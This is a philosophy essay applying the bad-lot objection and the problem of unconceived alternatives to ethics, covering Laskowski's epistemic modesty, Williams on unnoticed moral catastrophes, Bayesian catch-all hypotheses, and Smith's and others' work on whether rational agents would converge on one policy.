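Philosophers of science have raised the problem of unformulated rivals against *inference to the best explanation*, the rule that one should believe whichever available hypothesis best explains the evidence. In *Laws and Symmetry*, van Fraassen objects that scientists can compare only the hypotheses they have thought of, so the one they choose may be "the best of a bad lot". To believe it, they must already think that the truth is more likely than not to be among those hypotheses, and comparing them can't show that.

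In his example, one of the first six horses in a race will probably win, and horse No. 1 is the best of them. It doesn't follow that No. 1 will probably win. It might have a 20% chance and the other five 12% each, which gives the six an 80% chance between them.

The objection carries over to ethics almost unchanged, because it is about comparison in general, not physics. An agent who uses reflective equilibrium also picks the best of the policies she has thought of. She may have to act on one today, before she can find a better one. Van Fraassen answers that circumstances can force us to act on the best available alternative, but not to believe that it is a good one. A hiker may jump a crevasse because a night on the mountain would almost certainly kill her, even if she doesn't expect to reach the other side.

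Some philosophers accept the objection and revise the rule, while others argue that the objection is confused. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, calls these replies "revisionary" and "reactionary". Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, revises the rule so that people may infer the best explanation only once they have certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, which usually happens late in an inquiry. A well-read moral philosopher might meet a similar condition for policies that are easy to think of, but the correct policy may not be one of those.

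Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, denies that justification depends on comparing rivals. This is partly right, since D's fit with the agent's judgements supports it whatever other policies are on the list. But an unformulated policy might fit those judgements equally well and so have the same support.

She can avoid the problem by asking a less specific question. If there is a correct policy, it either permits breaking a promise in some situation or never does, and this is true even of policies nobody has formulated. If she is sure that one may miss a trivial appointment to prevent a serious accident, she can rule out every policy that never permits breaking a promise, including D. She then knows something about the correct policy, though she still can't identify it.

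### Theories that scientists failed to think of

Van Fraassen's argument shows only that the truth may be missing from the list. In 2006 the philosopher of science Kyle Stanford offered historical evidence that it often is. *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* illustrates his argument with general relativity, which can explain all the data Newton had, although nobody conceived of it until the twentieth century. A careful physicist of Newton's day could have eliminated every known rival to Newton's theory and still been wrong. Stanford infers that scientists today are probably overlooking serious alternatives too.

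The worry about unconceived alternatives is older than Stanford's argument. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, quotes the physicist Pierre Duhem asking whether we shall ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable. Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, replies that if scientific realists can answer the familiar argument from science's many discarded theories, they can answer Stanford in the same way. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* objects that it is unclear which parts of science the argument applies to.

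Part of Stanford's argument has a parallel in ethics. Moral philosophers have repeatedly failed to think of theories their successors took seriously. Ancient philosophers compared several accounts of how to live, but Scanlon's contractualism was not among them, and I doubt their judgements about cases would have ruled it out.

Physicists know that general relativity, which nobody had formulated in Newton's time, is better than Newton's theory because they have checked it against measurements that Newton couldn't make, but moral philosophers don't agree that contractualism is better than the theories that came before it. The history of ethics therefore shows that earlier lists of policies were incomplete, but not that they left out the correct policy, which may have been stated as early as the fifth century BC.

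Baumann also points out that scientific realists believe what our best theories imply about things nobody can observe, whereas moral realists traditionally claim only that there are some moral truths. A moral realist could therefore accept that every ethical theory so far is false. That would be a problem for the agent, who wants to know what to do. An unformulated policy could match D in every case she has considered and still forbid something she does every day without thinking.

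### How utilitarianism keeps acquiring clauses

Laskowski goes further than Stanford and holds that we will never know the one true ethical theory, a view he calls *epistemic modesty*. He illustrates it by repeatedly refining a simple utilitarian theory, on which one ought to do whatever maximises pleasure at the time.

The first case comes from Fred Feldman. Someone has three ways to spend the day, each with a preparatory step:

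| Plan | Pleasure from preparing | Pleasure from the main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Gather tools, then work in the garden | −1 | +12 |
| Load the truck, then go to the dump | +1 | +8 |
| Mix paint, then start painting the house | −2 | −15 |

The theory requires loading the truck first, because that is the most pleasant preparation, and then working in the garden. But loading the truck rules out working in the garden. The obvious fix is to evaluate whole sequences of acts. The garden sequence then scores 11, the dump sequence 9 and the house sequence −17.

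In the second case, from Michael Zimmerman, Brenda has invited her ex-fiancé Alf to her wedding. It would be best if he accepted and behaved himself, second best if he declined, and worst if he came and misbehaved. He could behave, but he wouldn't. Possibilists say he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best sequence of actions he could carry out, while actualists say he ought to decline, because he would misbehave if he came. Laskowski thinks Alf should decline, so he adds actualism to the theory.

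The third case, from Allan Gibbard, involves two people who can each press button A or button B. The result is best if both press B, second best if both press A, and terrible if they press different buttons. Suppose both press A. Neither could have improved the result by pressing B alone, so each did the best thing available given what the other did. Yet together they could have done better. Laskowski concludes that the theory must include group obligations as well as individual ones. He ends his revisions there, with a theory named "Benthamite Collectivist Actualist Sequentialist Act Utilitarianism".

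The garden case is a problem only for a theory that ignores later pleasure, and W, which requires whatever produces the greatest total wellbeing, counts later effects. But Alf's invitation exposes a real gap in W, because "whatever produces the greatest total" could refer to what Alf would do after accepting or to what he could do. W is therefore at least two policies, which agree about the stranger and the promise but disagree about the wedding.

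Laskowski bases his modesty on this pattern. Until somebody had distinguished individual from group obligations, nobody could state a theory that included the distinction, let alone know it. He expects there will always be distinctions we haven't noticed.

He doesn't think this is unique to utilitarianism. Writers on the ethics of war used to distinguish the rules for starting a war from the rules for fighting it. More recently they have added rules for what to do afterwards, and then rules for ending it. Beginning with self-evident principles instead of cases doesn't help either, since Sidgwick kept revising the wording of his principles through seven editions of his book.

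If Laskowski's judgements about the cases are right, we already know that the true theory applies to sequences of acts, makes obligations depend partly on what people would actually do, and includes group obligations. He also allows that an unlimited mind, such as God's, could work out the rest of the theory by considering every case.

### Whether the refinements run out

The fact that there have always been more ethical policies to formulate does not guarantee that there always will be. European explorers kept finding continents that were new to them until there were none left. Someone reasoning from their record in 1800 could have correctly predicted another continent, but not an endless series of them.

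A calculation shows how different the two conclusions are. Suppose that philosophers have made 30 rounds of refinement, and each revealed a new ethically significant feature. Suppose also that beforehand we considered every rate of success, from 0% to 100%, equally likely. By a rule that goes back to the French mathematician Laplace, after n successes in a row the probability that the next m rounds will all succeed is

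(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

With n = 30, the probability that the next round will reveal something is 31/32, or about 97%. The probability that all of the next m rounds will do so is 51% for m = 30 and 3% for m = 1,000, and it approaches zero as m grows. So the record makes another discovery very likely, but it doesn't support an endless series of them.

Laskowski could object that the starting assumption is unfair to him, because spreading the probability evenly over every possible success rate gives a rate of exactly 100% zero probability. If we instead give his hypothesis a 50% probability at the start and spread the other 50% evenly, the same history makes us 97% confident that he is right. The answer therefore depends mostly on what we believed before we looked at the history.

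Zhao suggests that people might start with different beliefs partly because they disagree about whether moral facts are part of the natural world. Realists who think they are tend to expect a simple theory, because they think nature has simple explanations, while realists who think moral facts are separate from nature have less reason to expect one. Ross believed there were fewer than a dozen ethically significant features, an idea Laskowski calls quaint. A short list could still be right, because many of the distinctions philosophers have drawn since then may turn out to be applications of a few basic features.

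Endless refinements would also matter less if they became smaller. Suppose the latest one changed the correct verdict in 4% of the situations that people actually face, and each later one will change half as many as the one before. All the later refinements together would then change at most 4%, because 2 + 1 + 0.5 and so on never exceeds 4. The agent would never have the complete policy, but she could be right about nearly everything she does. If every refinement changed 4%, however, ten more could change as much as 40%.

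The record doesn't clearly show whether philosophers discover the important distinctions first. Laskowski's last refinement adds a verdict about the pair but doesn't change the verdict about each person's choice of button. But Parfit didn't pose his problem about population size until 1984, and its answer determines whether an enormous number of barely good lives is better than a few excellent ones.

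Laskowski could be right about human beings even if the list of significant features is finite, because it might be too long for us to complete. Even if we completed it, we might not be able to tell. Someone who has found all 50 features is in much the same position as someone who has found 50 out of 60 and hasn't had a new idea for a while.

### Catastrophes that nobody has noticed

A missing distinction could cause great harm. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Williams (2015) argues that our society is probably committing some terrible wrong without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing, such as slavery, for which many members of a society share responsibility. He assumes moral realism, because someone who thinks morality is whatever a society accepts would deny that a whole society could be wrong in this way.

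Williams's first argument is historical. Nearly every society has oppressed some group, fought needless wars or tortured prisoners, and many of those involved sincerely thought they were doing right. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice while they crucified people and kept slaves. Williams finds it hard to believe that his generation is the first to have no such blind spot. He admits that he isn't a historian and that this is largely his impression.

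A society can be confident and wrong about something as important as slavery. If slavery was wrong, the societies that defended it were badly mistaken, and if it wasn't, we are. One might object that the argument from past moral errors relies on our moral beliefs to condemn the past while giving us reason to doubt them, but I don't think this weakens the argument much.

Williams's second argument is that small risks add up. Suppose we are 95% sure of each of 15 independent claims, such as that our prisons are not a catastrophe, or that our treatment of the world's poor is not one. The probability that all 15 are true is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, so we are more likely than not to be wrong about at least one.

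He calls these figures conservative, partly because many of the possible mistakes exclude each other. For example, we can't be punishing criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 mistakes excluded each other, the probability that we are making one of them would be 15 × 5%, or 75%. But the probability could be much lower than he suggests. If all 15 claims depended on one assumption, so that they were either all true or all false, the probability of a catastrophe would be 5%.

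People already argue about most of the possibilities Williams lists, such as abortion and the slaughter of animals. People also argued about many past catastrophes, since slave-owning societies had critics whom the majority ignored. These cases are evidence that people reject correct views, not that nobody has thought of them. Williams also includes the possibility of an issue that no one has raised. As an example his readers have probably never considered, he suggests that each human brain may contain a second consciousness, which the dominant one orders around. The United States would then have 300 million slaves whom nobody has tried to help.

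That would be a terrible discovery, but it wouldn't require a new policy, because W already requires us to take the wellbeing of any conscious being into account. The mistake would be about brains. A society could accept the correct policy and still cause a catastrophe because it was wrong about such facts.

His arithmetic does apply to unformulated policies, though. At most one policy is correct, so their probabilities add up. If there are 200 unformulated policies, each with a 0.1% chance of being correct, the chance that one of them is correct is 20%, even though none would be worth worrying about individually.

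### A probability for the unknown

Suppose the agent accepts that figure and gives the catch-all, the hypothesis that the correct policy is none of those formulated so far, a starting probability of 0.2. For simplicity, assume that W, D and S are the only policies formulated so far. She reduces their probabilities in proportion, to 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16. She then applies Bayes' rule to the same two judgements as before, that one should keep the promise in case 2 and give to the stranger in case 3.

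As before, D predicts the pair of judgements with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and W and S each predict it with a probability of 0.24. She now needs a figure for the catch-all. These are the results if it predicts the judgements as well as D does, and if it predicts them as badly as W does:

| Hypothesis | Start | Catch-all at 0.64 | Catch-all at 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
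| D | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| S | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Catch-all | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

Without a catch-all, D's probability reached 0.64. With one, it ends at 0.46 or 0.56, and if it ends at 0.46, she should think D is probably incorrect.

The catch-all covers every policy that nobody has yet formulated, so it has no verdicts of its own. The probability it gives to an agent's judgements is an average over all the policies it contains, weighted by how likely each one is. Nobody can tell her what that average is, because calculating it would require knowing what the policies are. Rowbottom, in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon on the same difficulty in science. Salmon called the question "utterly intractable", because answering it would mean predicting the future history of science.

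The starting value of 0.2 for the catch-all is also a guess. If she had started with 0.5 and again reduced the others in proportion, D would have ended at 0.25 or 0.40.

Rowbottom points out that such probabilities can change suddenly when someone thinks of a new theory. Suppose the agent has settled on 0.24 for the catch-all, so D has a probability of 0.56. Then she hears of Ross's policy for the first time. It agrees with both her judgements, and she finds it so plausible that she thinks it should have had 0.15 of the 0.2 she set aside. When she repeats the calculation, Ross's policy gets 0.22 and D falls to 0.48, even though she hasn't judged any new cases or found any mistake in her old judgements.

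Salmon's own solution was to leave out the catch-all and compare only the theories people have thought of. D is about 2.7 times as likely as W in both columns of the table, so the agent can say D is better supported without knowing anything about the catch-all. But as Rowbottom says, doing better than the known rivals has no obvious connection with being close to the truth. It also doesn't show that every rival has been ruled out.

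More judgements would help only up to a point. Suppose that one unformulated policy, with a starting probability of 0.02, agrees with D about every case she will ever consider. Each new judgement leaves the odds between them at 16 to 1 in D's favour. Even if she eliminates every policy except these two, D's probability can't rise above 0.32/0.34, or about 94%.

### Checking one's own search

The agent could give the catch-all a probability close to zero if she had good reason to think her search had missed nothing. Van Fraassen discusses a confident version of this idea under the name "Privilege", which holds that human beings naturally tend to think of the right range of hypotheses.

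He doubts that evolution could have given us such an ability. Moths in industrial England became darker because the light ones were more vulnerable, not because the moths anticipated what would suit their surroundings. Similarly, our ancestors' success at surviving doesn't make our new theories likely to be true. Such an ability seems at least as doubtful in ethics, since imagining every possible policy wouldn't obviously have helped anyone survive.

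Alternatively, the philosopher Alvin Plantinga holds that God made us able to reach the truth. Van Fraassen replies that God might have enabled us to tell love from lust, or charity from hypocrisy, without making us good at guessing about quarks. This reply is weaker in ethics, because love and charity are part of the subject, so a believer could reasonably trust her moral perception more than her physics. But she could recognise hypocrisy in herself and still be unable to list every policy that might be correct.

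Without such a guarantee, she might search again. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that her list contains the correct policy. If a second search would find a missing policy half the time, and it finds nothing, she can raise that figure to about 67%. If it would find a missing policy only 2% of the time, she can raise it only to just over 50%. So she has to know how good she is at finding policies she has missed, and she can't learn that from a failed search.

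Her colleague could help by making a list of his own. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. If each of them lists 20 plausible policies and 16 appear on both lists, he has found 80% of hers, which suggests that his 20 are about 80% of the total. The total would then be about 25. Their lists contain 24 different policies between them, so only one would be missing. But this assumes that they searched independently and that every policy was equally easy to find. If the colleague had the same teachers and has the same kind of brain, the two of them could agree almost perfectly and miss the same policies.

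If an agent uses a second method to check her method of searching for rival policies, the second method needs checking too. At some point she must either rely on a method she hasn't checked or use a method to check that same method.

Defenders of common sense will object that this proves too much, since nobody can check her memory without relying on it, and we don't conclude that memory is worthless. This is a fair reply to the claim that the agent should distrust all her moral judgements. But trusting her memory means believing what she remembers, not assuming that she has forgotten nothing. To certify that her search for rival policies was complete, she would need to trust that there are none she has failed to imagine. Van Fraassen imagines a frog that notices small moving things but can barely see anything that keeps still. The frog can't infer from its success in catching flies how many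 enemies are sitting still nearby.

She might hope for outside help. Laskowski considers an alien that has studied our solar system for 150,000 years, knows exactly what our moral words refer to, and could tell us the true theory. If the alien says that she should keep the promise in case 2, she will probably be inclined to believe it. If it says that she should break the promise, she must use her own judgement to decide whether the alien has noticed something she missed or has misunderstood what she means by "should".

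## Whether unlike agents would reach the same policy

The alien could know which policy is correct without living by it. It could also live by some other policy and think that the agent is the one who is mistaken. So when someone says that W holds for every agent, however strange, she could mean any of these:

- W is correct for the alien too, so the alien ought to give up the benefit in case 3, where a stranger gains more than the giver loses.
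- The alien would believe this if it reasoned well.
- Believing it would lead the alien to give.

A policy can apply to an agent that doesn't know about it or doesn't follow it, just as a speed limit applies to a driver who missed the sign and to one who saw it and speeds anyway. The alien might also give because it happens to be fond of strangers, even if W is incorrect.

Philosophers disagree about which agents moral requirements apply to. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, accepts that kangaroos and great white sharks act on beliefs and desires, but thinks they have no reasons that could justify or condemn what they do. To have such reasons, a creature must at least be able to think that ignoring them would leave it open to criticism. Smith wants every agent who can think this to have the same obligations, and he objects that too few people have obligations under David Gauthier's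 and Gilbert Harman's theories. On Gauthier's theory, only agents whose minds others can partly read have obligations. On Harman's, only people who share certain cooperative intentions do, so an alien too powerful to need our cooperation might owe us nothing.

### A map of the possible answers

The six possibilities in Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* differ on correctness, discovery and motivation. Dai uses *internalists* for those who think that believing one ought to do something always brings some motivation to do it, and *externalists* for those who deny this.

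| Possibility | Dai's label | Is one set of values correct for all? | Would most intelligent beings find it? | Would it move them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. There are facts about what everyone should value, and most intelligent beings come to share those values | realist, internalist | yes | yes | yes |
| 2. There are such facts, but they move only a part of each mind | realist, externalist | yes | yes | partly |
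| 3. There are only facts about how to turn one's drives and intuitions into consistent preferences | relativist | no, only a method | perhaps the method | towards different ends |
| 4. There is no correct method, but each person's reflection settles somewhere | subjectivist | no | each finds her own values | towards her own ends |
| 5. Reflection may never settle, though there are facts about rationality | moral antirealist | no | nothing to find | no |
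| 6. There are no facts about rationality either | normative antirealist | no | nothing to find | no |

Even the first possibility allows exceptions. Dai mentions "paperclip maximizers", hypothetical agents that want only more paperclips, and supposes that they would be rare or that more sophisticated minds would take them over.

The map has no row for a policy that is correct for everyone but that most intelligent beings would never find. Laskowski's unknowable true theory would belong there, and perhaps the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's view would too. Dai reports Yudkowsky as saying that there are facts about what every intelligence should value, but that only humans are likely to discover them and care. Dai puts this view under 3 or 4 because he reserves "moral facts" for facts that most intelligent beings could discover and find at least somewhat motivating. This classification is partly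 a choice of words, and it leaves open a substantive question about what Yudkowsky means by "should" when he applies it to an alien.

One commenter suggested that humans might come to share values even if intelligent beings in general did not. Dai counts this as a version of 4 or 5. Such agreement among humans would be good news for the agent and her colleague, but they could not infer anything about the alien's values from it.

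### Smith's claim about fully rational agents

Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) defended a view close to the first possibility. He argued that anyone has reasons to act only if all fully rational agents would end up with the same desires, and that we can be fairly confident they would. A fully rational agent, in his sense, has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes choosing effective means, imagining the options vividly and making one's desires coherent and unified.

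Smith needs every *possible* fully rational agent to agree, including those who began with desires nothing like ours, because the agreement cannot be a coincidence. Even if everyone alive wanted only as much pleasure in the world as possible, he thinks this would be an accident, because people could have wanted something else.

Smith expected reasoning to produce this agreement by changing people's beliefs about what is desirable. If the colleague convinces the agent that it would be better to break the promise in case 2, the agent will start to want to break it, provided she is coherent. Smith thought that as arguments improved, people's beliefs about what is desirable would converge, and their desires would then converge too.

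Perfect information won't make everyone prefer beer to wine, but Smith answered that this is no counterexample, because a person's tastes are part of her circumstances. A beer drinker can agree that if she preferred wine, she would have a reason to go to the wine bar. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, counts this answer as a virtue of the theory but thinks it doesn't cover ideals. Someone who dislikes spinach is usually happy to eat it if she comes to like it, whereas someone who opposes cruelty wants not to be cruel even if she comes to enjoy it. Ideals can also be personal. A man may want to dress well even at a time in his life when he no longer cares about clothes, without thinking that people who dress badly are irrational or immoral. For Smith to be right, rational agents would have to agree about which preferences are mere tastes and share all their ideals,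 including personal ones such as how to dress.

That is a serious problem for the claim that rational agents would share *all* their desires. It is less of a problem for the hope of a single ethical policy, since one policy can let people dress however they like.

Agents could also share a policy and still be in constant conflict. Two runners who each want to win have the same desire in one sense, but only one of them can satisfy it. Howard (2024), in *Convergence and the Agent's Point of View*, uses this example to ask what Smith's agents converge on. If they share desires such as "that I win", every rational agent in the universe could converge on S and still fight over everything. If they must all want the same outcomes instead, Howard thinks there is little room for a kind of reason that Smith accepted. In Smith's example, a father on a beach saves his own child and lets two strangers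 drown. His reason is that the child is *his*, which doesn't give the strangers' parents a reason to want the same thing.

### Whether reasons depend on agreement

Sobel also objects to the claim that without convergence nobody would have any reasons. The claim implies that if an alien who reasoned perfectly wanted different things from us, a person would have no reason to avoid pain, or to choose an ice cream she likes over one that disgusts her. It is hard to believe that her reason to avoid pain depends on what an alien wants.

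One of Smith's two arguments for the claim was that without convergence, "reason" would mean "reason for me" when one person used it and "reason for you" when another did, so they couldn't disagree. Sobel answers that they could still disagree about a particular person's reasons. Whether the agent has a reason to keep the promise would depend on what *she* would want if she deliberated properly, and her colleague could be wrong about that, just as he could be wrong about how red wine affects her body.

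Smith's other argument was that desires that vary from person to person are arbitrary and so can't justify anything. Sobel replies that a preference for chocolate over vanilla is arbitrary in this sense but still a good reason to choose chocolate. These replies seem right, but they defend only reasons that depend on what an agent wants. They don't show that the follower of S has a reason to help a stranger he doesn't care about.

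The evidence for convergence was mainly historical. Smith pointed out that moral argument often leads people to agree, and that disagreements that once seemed permanent have ended. Sobel thinks we need to know why they ended. People have often won moral arguments with false premises, or against opponents who were in no position to object. Many arguments were also between people who already shared a moral vocabulary and upbringing. To support Smith's claim, we would need cases in which very different cultures came to agree because the arguments were good. Smith also thought that religious belief had held back moral reasoning. If so, much past agreement, which relied on religion, is a poor guide to what fully informed people would conclude.

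Even if all humans came to agree, they might do so because of traits that an alien could lack. Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, suggests that people begin with similar desires and may also have a natural tendency to move towards each other's views.

### How the original argument failed

Hubin also doubts that correct deliberation brings people's views closer together. Someone who begins with slightly more egalitarian views about income tax than her neighbour could end up as a radical egalitarian, while he ends up opposing nearly all redistribution. Both might have learned more facts and made their desires more unified. There might also be two equally good ways to unify a single person's desires, as with the agent in the computer model who could end up with either the promise principle or the wellbeing principle. There would then be no fact about what that person would want if she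 were fully rational.

Smith now accepts that his 1994 argument doesn't work. He explains the problem, which he credits to Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Each carefully considers the other's premises and finds what seem to be good grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist. We want to say that at most one of them reasoned from credible premises, but we can't define credible premises as those that lead to the truth about what is desirable. On Smith's theory, that truth is whatever ideal reasoners would agree to want, so we would need to know what they would agree on before we could identify them.

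In 1994 Smith tried to avoid this by saying that people who fail to converge must be guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he couldn't define either without assuming which conclusions are correct.

Settling the dispute between Shinger and Shcanlon might not be enough for them to converge on the truth. Laskowski criticises Smith, Frank Jackson and Parfit for treating disagreement as the main obstacle to convergence. Two utilitarians who have never thought of the difference between individual and group obligations could agree about everything they have discussed. If the true theory includes that difference, neither of them believes it, even though they agree with each other.

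Smith could reply that his ideal agents have all the relevant true beliefs, so they would not overlook anything. But, as Hubin notes, Smith's theory would be circular if those beliefs included beliefs about what is valuable. An ideal agent might therefore know every ordinary fact about the two people and their buttons and still not notice that what they do *together* matters.

### What Smith puts in its place

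The new argument is an early form of the constitutivist derivation in *The Ethics of Agency*, and it doesn't start from anybody's moral beliefs. It holds that an ideal agent must want everyone to have the abilities of an agent and must want not to interfere with anyone's use of them. All possible ideal agents therefore share these two desires. They can differ about everything else, and Smith says he was wrong to worry about that, because the differences leave people free to choose how to live.

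Smith argued in 1994 that agents would reach the same desires by reasoning well from wherever they began, but by 2024 he secures agreement by counting agents as ideal only if they have the two desires. Hubin had warned that it would be too easy to guarantee convergence by writing the desires into the definition of a rational agent. Smith does better than that, because he argues that agents with these desires are more reliably able to do what they have most reason to do, and that his account of them needs nothing beyond science. But he compares his ideal agent with only one rival conception, and defers the argument that his is the best.

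If his argument works, it helps Shinger and Shcanlon somewhat. They could start again from the reasons to help and not to interfere, instead of from the moral judgements each feels most sure of. But the weights of those reasons are vague, so the two could still reach different policies.

Smith's argument is also much more about what applies to the alien than about what the alien will do. An ideal agent knows her moral reasons and acts on them, but the alien may be far from ideal. The alien could understand the argument and still ask why it should want to be an ideal agent, which is Enoch's question again. Smith says only that it is not absurd to hope that agents like us will one day live as ideal agents do.

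### Caligula and the man who ignores Tuesdays

Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly coherent version of Caligula, the Roman emperor remembered for his cruelty, and the philosopher Sharon Street has used the character to explain her own view. This Caligula values making other people suffer above everything else. He has no false beliefs about his victims and knows exactly how much he is hurting them. He chooses effective means and has no other desires that conflict with his cruelty. His policy of producing as much suffering in others as he can is about as simple and general as W.

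Correcting his factual beliefs or making his desires more unified would not change him. Hubin made the same point about someone who wants other people's suffering and death for its own sake. Hubin didn't claim that such people exist, but convergence is a matter of luck if it requires that none do.

Street is an antirealist who thinks that what people have reason to do depends on what they value, so she accepts that the coherent Caligula has good reason to torture people. She also stresses that he would be very unlike any real human being. The historical Caligula presumably wanted things that his cruelty put at risk, such as staying alive, so he might have had reason to stop. Everyone else can still have excellent reasons to lock up the coherent Caligula.

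Realists usually find this unacceptable. Their best-known example, from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), involves only the agent's own suffering. A man cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he does not care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a slightly painful one next Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt much more and that he will be the one who feels it. When Tuesday comes, he will mind the pain as much as anyone would.

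Parfit thinks this pattern of concern is irrational, even though it involves no mistake about the facts, because the fact that an agony will fall on a Tuesday is no reason to care about it less. On this view, a rational person must respond to reasons as well as be coherent, and the awfulness of agony is a reason to avoid it on any day. The realist can then say that Caligula is coherent but fails to see the strongest reasons there are, much as a person with consistent beliefs can be wrong about nearly everything.

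An antirealist who dislikes Parfit's conclusion could try to explain what is wrong with the man without appealing to such reasons. One explanation is that his desires would be more unified if he dropped the exception for Tuesdays, but less unified desires aren't obviously mistaken. Hubin imagines someone who likes strawberries, raspberries and oranges but not blackberries or tangerines, and asks what error this person is making. A better explanation is that the man will object to his own choice when Tuesday arrives. This fits well with Smith's new theory, in which an ideal agent does not interfere with what she will want later.

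Neither explanation applies to Caligula in the same way. His desires are already unified, and he will be as pleased with his cruelty on Tuesday as he is today. The objection has to come from his victims, and he doesn't care what they want. Parfit's example is good evidence that something beyond logic and factual accuracy can count against a person's desires, but weaker evidence that the same thing counts against Caligula's.

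In a 2009 paper, Street defends even the man who doesn't care about pain he will suffer on Tuesdays. She thinks he seems obviously irrational largely because we picture an ordinary human being with one peculiar gap, and that he seems less so once we imagine in detail what such a creature would have to be like. She may be right, but the realist can still ask whether the agony on Tuesday gives the man any reason to choose Wednesday. Most people think it does, and they don't seem to be making a claim about his psychology.

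The realist reply therefore supports the view that the correct policy applies to Caligula, but it lowers the chance that every coherent agent would discover the policy or care about it. If rationality requires responding to reasons that coherence can't reveal, an agent who lacks the ability to respond to such reasons can reflect forever without finding them.

### Whether people would converge even in good conditions

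Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill focus more on what people would do than on what ideal agents would want. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they ask whether, in reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to accurately understand what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to bring it about. They mean motivation to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who wants to help the poor, but wouldn't change course if she learned that something else was better, doesn't have this motivation.

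They think convergence of this kind is unlikely. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so people who roughly agree could still want futures that are nearly worthless by each other's standards.

Today's wide agreement is less encouraging than it looks. People who disagree about what ultimately matters can all value health and wealth, because these are useful for almost any purpose. This resembles case 1, where W, D and S all require helping the stranger. The agreement may end when people have the technology to pursue their final aims directly. One person might then want a life of undifferentiated bliss, which someone who cares about satisfying preferences would consider a waste.

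#### If moral realism is true

If there are moral facts, people are more likely to end up with the same moral beliefs. But the correct view need not be close to anything people now want, and Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that most of us would find it strange or even alien. If externalism is true, people could accept the correct view and carry on as before. If internalism is true, accepting it would motivate them to act on it, so they might prefer not to find out what it is, just as some people avoid being lectured about charity.

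The point about avoidance is weaker than the point about indifference. A person can't avoid an argument because of its conclusion unless she already suspects what the conclusion is. Someone who has no idea which view is correct can't avoid it so easily, though she could refuse to think about ethics at all.

The evidence is better that people often don't act on what reflection might tell them. Suppose you are buying your partner a birthday present, and you suspect that after countless years of reflection you would no longer see why your partner matters more than a stranger. You would probably buy the present anyway. Greater wealth also doesn't seem to make people much more generous. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. A 5% return would give them $800 billion a year without reducing that wealth, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of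 that income.

#### If moral realism is false

If there are no moral facts, a person's morality might depend on what she would want after ideal reflection. She would then be more easily moved by the result, but it is harder to see why different people would reach the same one. An antirealist could say that there is one correct way to reflect. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this hard to combine with antirealism, since the grounds for doubting that there are correct values are much the same as those for doubting that there is a correct procedure for choosing them.

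If people may reflect in their own ways, they must settle many questions with nothing to guide them to the same answers. Even if two people both become utilitarians who care only about pleasure, they still have to decide which experiences are best, including kinds that nobody has ever had. They also have to decide how much to trust their starting intuitions and how far they are willing to depart from them.

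Suppose there are 20 such questions and two people have a 90% chance of agreeing on each. If agreement on each question is independent of the others, they have only a 12% chance of agreeing on all of them. The figure would be higher if agreement on one question made agreement on others more likely. A few small disagreements would be harmless if a wider range of futures were among the best.

#### What could pull different minds together

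One reply is that many moral disagreements rest on factual mistakes or bad reasoning, which people might correct with help from artificial intelligence that reasons far better than any human. The Forethought essay discusses this as a serious possibility, and it is a good reason to expect more agreement than we have now. But correcting these errors wouldn't settle case 2 or case 3, which already state the relevant facts.

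A stronger counterargument is that something about ethics itself could lead different minds to the same view. Anyone who feels agony may learn from the feeling that it is bad. If this is a discovery and not just a dislike, creatures with completely different histories could make it. The arguments for the correct view might also be much better than those for any other view, as in mathematics. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that either could produce broad agreement among humans, aliens and artificial minds. They think such broad agreement, or almost none, is more likely than a world in which humans converge with each other but not with anyone else, because they think shared human preferences are too imprecise to lead people to such a specific view.

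Experience alone would not lead us to W. A follower of S knows from his own case that agony is bad, and concludes that he should avoid his own. Caligula knows that agony is bad for his victims, which is why he causes it. Both still need a reason to care about pain that they don't feel. An agent that had never felt anything would not even know from experience that agony is bad.

### Words that do the work of "wrong"

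The agent and the alien might be talking about different things, although we have assumed so far that they aren't. Suppose the alien's people have a word that they use as we use "wrong", but apply to different acts. They teach it to their children, blame those who do what it describes, and feel guilty when they do it themselves.

In the early 1990s the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons described a case like this, which they called Moral Twin Earth. It builds on a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, in which a distant planet has a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical structure, which he called XYZ. The planet's inhabitants use their word "water" for XYZ. If a visitor from Earth says "water is H₂O" and a local says "water is XYZ", both can be right, because they are talking about different liquids.

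Horgan and Timmons used the comparison against realists such as Boyd, who thought that a moral word refers to whatever property regulates people's use of it. Suppose this is a property W describes on Earth but one D describes on Twin Earth, perhaps because people there feel more guilt and less sympathy than we do. A visitor from Earth says breaking the promise in case 2 is right, and a local says it is wrong. On Boyd's view, this should be like the conversation about water. Each says something true about a different property, and once they understand this, they have nothing left to argue about.

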